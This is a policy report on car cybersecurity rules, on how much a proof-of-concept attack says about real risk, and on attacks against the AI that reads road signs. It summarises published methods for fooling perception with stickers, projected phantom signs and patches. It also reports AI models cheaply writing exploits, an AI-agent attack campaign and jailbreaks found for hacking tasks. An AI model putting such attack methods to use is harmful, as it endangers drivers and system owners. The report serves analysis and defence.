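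FIA, the international motoring federation, wanted vehicles to be kept secure for their whole lives. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consumer views on automated and connected vehicles* (2019) records a November 2019 meeting at which Britain's representative questioned whether the 1958 agreement allowed such a requirement. OICA, the carmakers' association, agreed with him. Germany's representative said that everyone accepted the goal and disagreed only about how to regulate it. ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, suggested as a compromise that makers supply security patches for as long as a car's communications worked.

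The final text requires the management system to cover the period after production until no vehicle of that type is still in use. In May 2026, however, Germany asked WP.29's working group what legal basis such provisions have, which authority they address, and what happens when a manufacturer goes out of business, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The authority's power depends on the maker wanting to sell more cars. While a model is in production, the authority can threaten to withdraw the model's approval. After production ends, it can still threaten to withdraw the certificate that the company needs for newer models, but a bankrupt company has no newer models to sell. Some owners of older cars may therefore have no one to repair a new flaw, even though the rules formally cover their vehicles.

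In spring 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Britain also proposed that the authority approving a vehicle must be the one that certified the maker's management system. This would make it clearer which authority should receive the maker's reports. A British paper had warned two weeks earlier of "huge consequences" for carmakers that use several authorities. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval at present, but Britain also suggested separate approvals for components, which could make suppliers directly answerable for their parts. None of the proposals that GlobalAutoRegs summarises for April and May would specify how long a "reasonable timeframe" is.

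### The United States and China

The United States took part in the UN talks, but its carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a rule that depends on prior approval (type approval) did not fit. In 2018 its expert asked for changes to suit self-certification, and a year later its representative suggested voluntary guidelines while the legal questions remained open. In January 2022 WP.29's working group adopted a version for countries without type approval, with support from the American and Chinese experts, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for recommendations on uniform provisions concerning cyber security and software updates* (2022). This version consists of recommendations that don't oblige any country to act.

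Congress considered a binding rule before the UN did. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the SPY Car Act on 21 July 2015, the day *Wired* published its Jeep article. The bill would have required NHTSA to mandate protection against hacking, including isolating critical systems. The senators reintroduced it in 2017 and 2019, and it failed each time. In 2017, the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have required makers of highly automated cars to have a written cybersecurity plan, but the Senate never passed it.

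NHTSA still relies on voluntary guidance and on recalls after sale. In March 2016, GAO warned that the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, had yet to define its role in responding to a real attack. The United States now restricts sales on one security ground. In January 2025, the Commerce Department banned certain connected-car technology linked to China or Russia, starting with software in model year 2027. That rule depends on who made the technology, so a carmaker can comply with it and still sell a car with an open port.

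China chose a mandatory national standard, GB 44495-2024. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will apply to existing types from 1 January 2028. Like Regulation 155, it requires a management system. It also sets technical requirements and test methods for areas such as external connections and software updates. Fixed tests make it easier to compare manufacturers' results, though they may become outdated quickly as attacks change. Regulation 155 adapts more easily to new attacks but leaves more to each authority's judgement.

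### Have cars become harder to attack?

The EU rules have at least taken some older designs off the market. In 2024 Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU because its electronics did not meet the new requirements. But Macans already on the road kept the same electronics, and nobody has shown that the models replacing such cars suffer fewer successful attacks.

Hacking contests give the most visible results. At Pwn2Own Automotive, held in Tokyo each January, researchers win money for attacking current products, and the makers then receive the details so they can fix the flaws. Contestants used 49 previously unknown flaws in both 2024 and 2025, and 76 in 2026. In 2026, one team took control of a Tesla's entertainment system through a USB connection.

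These totals depend on the prizes, the number of entrants and the products on offer, so they do not show that cars are getting worse. Most of the targets are charging stations and stereos that are sold separately from cars and do not need approval under Regulation 155. The contest also began after the EU rules took effect for new models, so there are no earlier results for comparison. A successful entry does prove that skilled people can still break a product on sale. The Tesla result shows that this includes equipment inside a modern car, although taking over an entertainment system does not mean an attacker can reach the brakes.

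Official assessments do not measure a change either. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), which brings together the EU countries' cybersecurity authorities, warned that each of a connected car's many communication channels gives attackers a possible way in. Adding more channels could offset the benefit of protecting each one better.

Carmakers must report to approval authorities each year on new attacks and whether protections still work. These reports may contain the best evidence, but Regulation 155 does not require anyone to publish them.

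## Does a proof of concept show a real risk?

A proof of concept shows that an attack is possible, but most possible attacks never happen. Attackers have used about 1% to 6% of published software vulnerabilities, depending on the counting method, and nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious takeover of a moving car's steering or brakes. Carmakers, judges and some security researchers therefore treat a demonstration alone as weak evidence of danger. AI models that write attacks cheaply have weakened some arguments for this view much more than others.

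### Rare skill and long preparation

On the day of the Jeep recall, FCA US told customers that hacking a vehicle "is not easy" and that two experts had needed months to control one SUV. It added that attacking a car behind Sprint's network block would also require "prolonged physical access" to the vehicle. People with that much skill can earn a good living legally, and a criminal with the same skill could probably make more money by attacking banks than cars.

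The first person to develop an attack needs far more skill than those who copy it, as the Kia and Hyundai thefts showed. AI models can now do much of that first attacker's work too. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a shortage of experts had been the main bottleneck in turning a published patch into an attack on unpatched computers, and that this bottleneck "has largely fallen away".

The table gives costs from the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it first released only to selected partners. The first three rows come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), and the last from *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026).

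| Task | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search the operating system OpenBSD for unknown flaws | A serious flaw 27 years old and several dozen other findings, in a thousand runs | Under $20,000 |
| Search FFmpeg, a widely used video library | Several flaws, one of them 16 years old, in several hundred runs | About $10,000 |
| Write an exploit for one known Linux flaw | A working exploit in half a day | Under $1,000 |
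| Write exploits for 21 recently patched Windows flaws | Eight working exploits, the slowest in 5.7 hours | About $15,700 |

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a working exploit in the morning. Software makers may be underestimating how easily flaws can now be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, yet Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14, according to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*.

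SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as saying that turning an exploit into a campaign "still requires further work". Less than three months later, a criminal used AI agents to do that work, attacking PaperCut, a print-management program, four days after its maker published a security advisory. GreyNoise, a company that studies attacks through a network of sensors, tracked the attacker, who ran a DeepSeek model through OpenAI's Codex software and went from an empty workspace to a first real victim in just under four hours.

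None of this involved a car. An AI agent can try an exploit many times on copies of Windows, while a car researcher needs the vehicle's hardware, software that the maker may not publish, and somewhere safe to test. The rarity of the skill required therefore still gives cars some protection, but much less to hosted AI models. *Policy Pulse* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and often needed only hours to develop them. The institute had privileged access before release, so an ordinary user might take longer.

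### No known malicious case

Neither FCA US nor NHTSA's inquiry confirmed any malicious use of the Jeep flaw, and the lack of confirmed misuse helped defeat the owners' claim in *Flynn*. The argument that a proof of concept doesn't show a real risk has grown stronger with time, since criminals have had about 16 years to copy the first published attack on a complete car.

Criminals have attacked cars in other ways, mostly to steal them. Besides the crude method used on Kias and Hyundais, thieves relay the signals of keyless fobs or connect devices to a car's internal network. The harm can be serious, but the thief wants a car that drives normally.

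Data leaks are a separate problem. In 2023 Toyota disclosed that a badly configured cloud system had exposed location data on about 2.15 million customers in Japan for roughly ten years. The company had no evidence that anyone had misused the data, and the error did not let outsiders control the cars.

The clearest case of malicious interference is from Austin, Texas, in 2010. As Wired reported at the time, a former employee of a car dealership logged in to the system the dealership used to immobilise the cars of customers who fell behind on payments. He disabled more than 100 cars and set off horns. The system could stop a car from starting but could not stop one already moving, so the victims were stranded but not in danger of a crash. He could reach every car on the system with a colleague's login and did not need an exploit.

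The public record up to 2026 includes thefts, data leaks and at least one mass immobilisation of vehicles, but no confirmed case of a malicious stranger taking over a moving car's steering or brakes.

### What can zero incidents prove?

When NHTSA opened its Jeep inquiry, it had no incidents on file for about 1.4 million vehicles. If attacks hit vehicles independently at a constant rate of λ per vehicle per year, the chance of seeing none in N vehicle-years is e^(−λN), which falls to 5% when λN is about 3. Zero incidents therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the attack rate.

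Most of the recalled vehicles were 2015 models, so one year is a reasonable guess for their average time on the road. N is then 1.4 million vehicle-years, and the bound is 3 ÷ 1,400,000, or about 2.1 attacks per million vehicle-years. The table shows how the bound changes with that guess.

| Assumed average exposure | Vehicle-years | Upper bound per million vehicle-years | Upper bound for the whole fleet, per year |
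|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7 million | 4.3 | 6 |
| 1 year | 1.4 million | 2.1 | 3 |
| 2 years | 2.8 million | 1.1 | 1.5 |

These numbers are arguably small. More than 100 people die on US roads each year for every million registered vehicles, and most attacks would presumably kill nobody. But a bound of three attacks a year still allows 30 over a decade, and General Motors lost *Carburetors* despite a forecast of at most three further injuries. The bound also covers only attacks that somebody recognised. If owners and makers recognised one attack in ten, the bound would rise to 30 a year.

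The calculation fails more seriously because attacks on shared software are not independent. A worn part breaks in one car without affecting the next, so every vehicle-year is a separate test. A software flaw can't be exploited until someone learns how, and that person can then attack every car within reach. A year without attacks on 1.4 million cars is therefore closer to one test than to 1.4 million, and it tests only whether anyone who knew the method chose to use it.

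The rule gives a very different answer if we count the fleet as a single target. If the oldest affected models had been on sale for two and a half years by July 2015, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 2.5, or 1.2 fleet-wide attacks a year, which rules out almost nothing. Even if such an attack came every two years on average, there would be a 29% chance of seeing none in two and a half years.

Attackers also choose when to strike, so a quiet period before a method becomes known is weak evidence about what will happen afterwards. On 30 August 2026, the PaperCut attacker had not yet used the two flaws on anyone. On 1 September, the attacker's agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and by the end of the next day the campaign had hit at least 395 organisations in 48 countries. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full administrative control at only 12 of them, so even a fast-spreading campaign may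 do less damage than its reach suggests.

The long absence of attacks on moving cars is better evidence that attackers lack a motive than that the attacks are difficult. A thief can sell a stolen car but earns nothing by crashing a stranger's. However, someone who wants to hurt people does have a motive, and so does a blackmailer who threatens to stop a carmaker's whole fleet.

### Most published vulnerabilities go unused

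*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) compared 192,035 published vulnerabilities with six and a half years of attack-sensor records, which showed attempts to exploit 12,243 of them, or 6.4%. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of the exploited flaws never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations. On these figures, a law requiring urgent action on every flaw would waste most of the effort.

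More recent figures are lower. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) divided the number of flaws newly known to be exploited by the number newly published. The result was 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from 2.7% in late 2023. The security company VulnCheck, which published his analysis, counts reports of exploitation, whereas Jacobs and colleagues counted any attempt that a sensor detected, including failures. Publications also rose by 45% in six months while newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%, which lowered the ratio. Attackers may still exploit the recently published flaws.

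These averages include many flaws for which nobody has shown a working attack. To judge a proof of concept, we need the rate of attacks on flaws that have one, and that rate depends heavily on the quality of the proof of concept. Jacobs and colleagues studied flaws with a ready-made exploit in Metasploit, a popular security testing toolkit, and found that sensors detected attempts to exploit 60.5% of them within a month. Metasploit's developers probably choose flaws that interest attackers anyway, so publishing the exploits may not have caused all of those attempts.

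Rough or fake demonstrations are a much weaker sign of real risk. VulnCheck (2026) found exploit code for 10,480 of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025. Much of the growth in exploit code came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work. In the same year, VulnCheck added about 420 vulnerabilities from 2025 to its list of those known to be exploited. Even if all 420 had public exploit code, they would be only 4% of the 10,480. A regulator should therefore check that a demonstration works before drawing conclusions from it.

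### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates, each day, the probability that someone will try to exploit a given published flaw in the next 30 days. Version 3, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, used 1,477 variables, including the flaw's age, the maker of the affected product, the words in the flaw's description and whether exploit code was public. The model is a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The team trained it on a year of attack records and tested it on records from December 2022, which were not in the training data.

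The table compares EPSS with simpler rules for deciding what to fix first, using the attacks recorded that month.

| Flaws to fix first | Share of all flaws | Share of attacked flaws covered | Share of fixes that hit an attacked flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those an attacker can use without an account | 70% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Those that let an attacker run code | 17% | 48% | 11.4% |
| Those on CISA's list of known exploited flaws | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
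| Those with a Metasploit exploit | About 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| Those with an EPSS score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |

The row for CISA's list matters most for law. A duty that applied only once a flaw was on the official list would have missed about 94% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit that month, though many of those attempts must have failed.

EPSS probabilities were also fairly accurate. Their mean squared error was 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for a forecaster who gave every flaw the same average probability. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, up from 0.514 for version 4. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

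EPSS offers little help for cars or AI models, though. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that it does not estimate how much damage an attack would do, so a flaw that stops a printer and one that stops a car's brakes can get the same score. Jacobs and colleagues warn that their sensors are poorly placed to detect attacks on vehicle networks. EPSS also covers only flaws with a CVE number, which most jailbreaks lack. The 6% figure may therefore be too high or too low for cars and AI models, and nobody has published a comparable figure for either.

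### How long do defenders have?

Defenders have less time to respond to the flaws that attackers do use. Garrity put the median time from publication to known exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. About 23% of the exploited flaws were already under attack on or before the day of publication. But the number exploited within a month of publication has stayed at roughly 200 per half-year since 2024, so attackers have not so far kept pace with the growing number of new flaws.

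*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attackers struck on average a week before the patch came out. The same measure stood at 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. This result does not conflict with Garrity's, because Garrity counts from publication instead of from the patch, and a few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can pull a mean far below a median. On either measure, a maker that waits for confirmed attacks before starting a repair will often finish too late for the first victims.

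### Do spectacular demonstrations distort priorities?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues raised this concern about AI in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Researchers had written many papers on fooling image-recognition models with changes too small for people to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real situation that would limit an attacker to such changes, and found none that was convincing. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of altering it imperceptibly.

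Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a related argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Researchers calculate gradients to find the change that will mislead a model most. The team examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found much cruder tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. Defenders who prepare for the attacks that earn recognition at conferences may neglect the ones that criminals use.

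This is a good argument against demonstrations that rely on unrealistic conditions, but not all demonstrations do. Miller and Valasek attacked an unmodified car over a commercial phone network. Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence should not reassure makers either, because it shows that attackers with modest skills succeed against AI systems in use. Regulators should therefore take a simple, crude attack at least as seriously as a sophisticated one. Criminals' preference for simple methods may also weaken if a model can carry out complicated attacks for them for $2,000 each.

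Garrity makes a similar complaint about AI developers' own announcements. Anthropic said its model had produced 23,019 findings in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing widely used software. He could trace only 126 to published vulnerabilities, and attackers had used just one. Part of the gap comes from withholding details until flaws are patched. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that publishing details would have been irresponsible because more than 99% of the flaws they had found still had no patch. But Garrity also notes that more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline without any update, so outsiders cannot easily check how serious they were.

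### What do forced fixes cost?

Companies can fix only so many flaws at a time. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies, which fixed about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month on average. An order to fix one flaw immediately therefore delays work on others that may be more dangerous. Patches can also crash the systems they are meant to protect, so IT teams have to test them first, and many require downtime, as Axios notes. Carmakers face similar burdens, which is partly why Britain exempted small production runs. Stricter AI safeguards also turn away legitimate users.

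The capacity argument is strongest for organisations that run thousands of other companies' products. A manufacturer has fewer products to watch, and one repair can protect every customer, so it has less reason to leave a serious flaw unfixed.

Releasing a patch now carries a new risk, because a model can turn it into an exploit within hours. SecurityWeek reports that Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of the devices in a managed fleet, while FCA US took more than a year to reach 90% of its recalled vehicles. A law that forces a carmaker to release a patch quickly but doesn't speed up installation could leave most owners exposed to attackers who have learned about the flaw from the patch. The answer is to block the attack route centrally first where possible, as Sprint did, and then repair the cars.

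### Does the AI model add anything?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that models anyone can download should be assessed by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do without them. By that standard, a jailbreak that yields only what a library book contains would add almost no risk. The paper's framework covers the threat, the existing risk and defences, the evidence of added risk, and how easily society could defend against it. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to misuse such as cyberattacks, they found the existing research too thin to establish how much risk these models added.

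The evidence that AI models can write exploits is no longer thin. Carlini and colleagues asked two successive Anthropic models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The older model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Criminals have started to benefit from such abilities. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported in November that Google and Mandiant had found a framework that exploited patched flaws without human input.

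Evidence of added harm is weaker. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI (1.3%), about the same rate as for other flaws, and concluded that the danger was overhyped. But that figure covers only flaws that AI found and researchers reported, so it leaves out attackers who use AI to exploit flaws that humans found. The flaws that AI finds may also be more dangerous on average. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports a Google analysis in which they were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely.

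The marginal-risk test is still the right one to apply to a jailbreak, but its result can change with every new model. The test also gives sceptics a better argument than the claim that AI adds nothing. If an attacker can download a model with the same abilities, fixing the jailbreak on the hosted one prevents little harm. The PaperCut attacker did not need to jailbreak an American company's model, because a DeepSeek model was good enough, and Axios reports that some open-source models already find flaws about as well as Mythos Preview. The argument is weaker for the most capable models while nothing comparable is freely available. It can also mislead if people apply it to each release separately, since many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

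### From a demonstration to an estimate of risk

A sound proof of concept shows that a particular version of a product has an exploitable flaw under stated conditions. It also sets an upper limit on how hard the attack is, because anyone who reuses the researchers' method should need less time and money than they did. It does not show how many people want to attack, how many targets they could reach, or how much harm would follow.

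Security teams already have a way to combine some of these facts. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a framework that produces a decision instead of a score. Teams using it first establish whether a flaw has no known exploit, a proof of concept or active attacks. They then assess how much control an attacker gains, whether outsiders can reach the system, and how safety would be affected. A proof of concept provides only part of this information, though a good one also provides evidence on control and reach.

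A rough estimate of expected yearly harm is the yearly chance of an attack multiplied by the number of targets it would reach and the chance of harm to each. To use invented numbers for the Jeep before Sprint's block, suppose there was a 1% chance each year of an attack on the fleet, that the attack would reach a tenth of the 1.4 million vehicles before anyone stopped it, and that one in 1,000 of those would crash. The expected toll would be 1.4 crashes a year, but 99 years out of 100 would have none and the remaining year would have 140, perhaps within an hour.

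Engineers can investigate two of those three inputs by measuring how many vehicles an attack could reach and testing what it does to them. The chance that somebody attacks is mostly a judgement about motive, cost and how widely the method is known, so it will usually be the least reliable number in the estimate. But it was possible to see that Sprint's block had lowered the risk without knowing that chance, even though the demonstration was as valid as before.

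## What has followed from attacks on the AI in cars?

No published attack on the AI that reads road signs and lane markings is known to have led to a recall or a regulator's order. Researchers have fooled such systems since 2017, first in the laboratory and later in cars on sale. When one team reported a break-in and two camera attacks on a Tesla, the company said it had fixed the flaw that allowed the break-in, but it dismissed the camera attacks as unrealistic.

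### Fooling a camera without breaking in

The Jeep attack worked because a radio accepted commands from strangers. An attack on perception changes what the car's cameras see, without tampering with its computers. Camera systems rely on neural networks, programs that learn from many labelled pictures to distinguish things such as stop signs and speed limit signs. A network may learn different patterns from the ones people use, so a few stickers can make it misread a sign that a human driver would see as a stop sign with graffiti on it. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Other attacks show the car an ordinary picture of a pedestrian or a sign, which it mistakes for a real one.

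During these attacks, the car's equipment works as built. The camera records the scene correctly, the neural network processes it as designed, and the brakes receive a genuine command from the proper sender. Separate networks and message authentication don't help, because they check where a command came from, not whether it was based on a correct reading of the road. The error comes from the millions of numerical settings that training produced, so engineers have no open port to close and no single line of code to fix.

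Attackers who target a car's AI usually have to alter something at the roadside, which affects only the cars that pass it, whereas the Jeep flaw exposed vehicles across a whole mobile network.

### From the laboratory to cars on sale

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They photographed it from various distances and angles, then filmed it from a moving car. Their main classifier, a program that assigns a label to a picture, misread the sign in every photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames. On a second classifier, stickers caused errors in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames.

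The team had built both classifiers and had full access to them when designing the stickers. A classifier also has an easier task than a car, which must first find the sign in a street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised that objection in reply to an early version of the work. Eykholt and colleagues answered that detectors, the programs that find objects in a scene, were outside the scope of their study, and that they had since extended the attack to one detector.

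Two later teams tested commercial products. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Model S. The lab used stickers on the road to lead the car into the oncoming lane, and an image to set off its automatic wipers. It did not need to hack into the car's systems for either test, but it did for a third, in which it steered the car with a wireless gamepad.

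In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and colleagues used light instead of stickers. They inserted a road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The car also braked for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road. A Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device, gave false alerts. An earlier version of the paper noted that an attacker could hack an internet-connected billboard without visiting the scene, which would extend the attack's reach, but acknowledged that nobody had yet seen such an attack outside research.

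These tests showed that attacks on particular products were possible, but not how often they would work on others. The best evidence on that comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The team borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading US brands and tried three published methods for hiding a sign, including the one from Eykholt's team. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using public sign-recognition models and hoped they would also work on the cars. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the driver a sign it should have shown.

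| Method | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Success in the commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 combinations |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 combinations |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 combinations |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The method with the best laboratory record failed on every car. Two attacks worked in all three attempts, both against the same car model's stop-sign recognition, and one of them used the method with the worst laboratory record. Laboratory success rates were therefore a poor guide to results on these cars. The team tested at 5 mph in good light on an empty rooftop car park, and rebuilt all three methods because their inventors had not released the code. The results could differ at road speed, or if an attacker had studied one car closely.

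### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for the failures. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it. These cars still responded to a sign that the researchers had shown for as little as one second and then hidden for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to fool it at every moment when it might notice the sign, while an attacker who wants to fake a sign only has to succeed once.

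In a simplified model, the car gets n independent glances at a sign and the attack fools each one with probability p. Hiding a sign then succeeds with probability pⁿ, and faking one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses 20 glances.

| Chance of fooling each glance | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance of faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 0% | 18% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 88% |
| 50% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
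| 90% | 12% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 82% | Almost 100% |

Successive glances at the same sign are not independent, so the true gap is smaller, but in the same direction. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory in their more detailed model, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% or so to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network. They tested only hiding on the four cars, so their low overall figure offers little reassurance about fakes such as Nassi's billboard sign.

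### Driving systems that use language models

Research in 2026 has moved on to vision-language models, which combine camera images with a language model and can explain a driving decision in words. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares attacks on several open-source systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. All the systems drive by camera alone. The patches are printable patterns placed in the scene, and the researchers designed them without using the systems' inner workings. Because the systems control the simulated car continuously, the researchers could trace how a mistake in interpreting the image affects the driving.

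*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether patches that work on one model also work on models with different designs. This question matters more for products, because an outsider will rarely have a carmaker's model to practise on. But both studies use research systems, and the earlier gap between laboratory models and commercial cars is a good reason not to treat their success rates as estimates for cars on sale.

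### How Tesla answered, and why regulators had little to act on

Tesla treated the two kinds of attack differently in its replies, which Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad test with security updates in 2017 and 2018. It called the lane test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. It rejected the wiper test because the researchers had put a television directly in front of the windscreen. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes Tesla as praising the lab's skill but ruling the report ineligible for a bug bounty.

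The objection to the television is fair, and is part of the wider criticism of unrealistic attack models. The argument about the driver is weaker, because it depends on people reacting in time while supervising a car that mostly steers itself. A driver may well correct a drift across the lane, but can do less about a sudden stop with another car close behind. The argument fails for a car with no driver.

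Wang and colleagues reported their two successful attacks to the manufacturer and agreed with the companies not to reveal which models they had tested. They list five models, four of which they tested, so owners cannot tell whether their car is the vulnerable one. As with OnStar, the secrecy protects drivers from copycat attacks but also spares the manufacturer any public pressure to act.

A regulator looking at these demonstrations would have found no known victims, and most of the products had a human driver who was supposed to be in charge. US defect law is also hard to apply here because it developed around parts that break. These failures occurred in tests rather than in normal operation, and "the network learned the wrong patterns" is a much vaguer engineering cause than an open port. Altering a stop sign is also a crime, and in the Kia case NHTSA reportedly declined to consider criminal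 acts.

Eykholt's team designed its stickers to resemble graffiti because real signs often have it. If a car also misreads signs altered by ordinary vandalism, dirt or snow, it fails in normal operation, without anyone attacking it. Evidence of such failures would probably help a defect case more than another demonstration with carefully designed stickers.

### A recall over behaviour on the road

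Failures on public roads can lead to a recall even when nobody has attacked the cars or been injured. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 driverless cars because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 such incidents, which put children at risk, and NHTSA had already opened an investigation.

In both the Waymo incidents and the laboratory studies, the software handled a scene wrongly although no part had broken. So the lack of a broken part can't by itself explain why the demonstrations led to no recall. The main differences are that the Waymo incidents needed no attacker and the cars had no driver to blame.

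Waymo's remedy was new software, but the school district said some violations came after the company first updated the cars. Regulators then had to judge how much improvement was enough.

### What would count as a remedy?

FCA US could demonstrate that its remedy worked by showing that the radio no longer accepted outside commands. Retraining a neural network rarely gives such a clear result. It may cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 10%, and a regulator then has to decide whether that counts as fixing the flaw.

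In the simplified calculation above, that improvement would almost eliminate the hiding of signs, but a fake sign would still work 88% of the time. A regulator should therefore set the target for what the car does over a whole approach to a sign, since a rate per image can make a poor remedy look good. It should also have someone other than the maker test the new version with new stickers, because a network trained on the published ones may recognise few others. The tests should also include ordinary signs, in case the retraining has made the car worse at reading them.

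A maker can also add a safeguard around the network. RSA Conference's *Securing Tesla and Mobileye from Split-Second Phantom Attacks* describes a countermeasure from the phantom research, in which four more neural networks check whether a detected object is real. The added networks can also make mistakes, but an attacker has to fool them as well as the original. If neither approach works well enough, the maker can restrict the feature, for example by letting the car display a sign but not brake for it.

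EU lawmakers have accepted safeguards that reduce, but don't eliminate, the risk of AI systems generating intimate images of people without their consent. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A similar test would suit perception systems in cars, provided that it set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

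### The rules in December 2026

| Instrument | Status | Effect on carmakers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, as amended | Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 | Robustness rule does not apply directly to vehicles |
| UN Regulation on automated driving (draft No. 185) | Approved by vote in June 2026, not yet in force | Will bind makers seeking approval in countries that apply it |
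| Parallel UN global technical regulation | Approved by vote in June 2026 | None until a country adopts it in national law |

ISO/PAS 8800 is the International Organization for Standardization's specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by shortcomings in an AI system's output as well as by errors and hardware faults, so it includes a network that misreads a sign even though nothing has broken. It gives engineers a method for arguing that a system is safe, but sets no legal deadline for repairing one.

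The AI Act comes closest to addressing these attacks explicitly. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, including, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. But the Act mostly leaves vehicles and certain other products to their own laws. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk systems in this group. The original list, which ETO reproduces, was the same but without Articles 60a, 110 and 111.

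The requirements can still reach cars indirectly. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII* sets out the articles that amend vehicle laws. Under these articles, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes later rules on AI safety components. Bird & Bird's *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles* described the same route when the Act was still a proposal. Taking a requirement into account is a weaker duty than applying it, and the Commission could adopt a softer version for cars. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but that date covers a different group and sets no deadline for carmakers.

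The UN regulation will matter more for driverless cars. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted in June, and all of them approved the regulation. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. To block it, at least 13 would have to object by the end of January 2027. The United States, which belongs only to the parallel 1998 agreement, voted for the matching global regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must then start its own process for adopting it.

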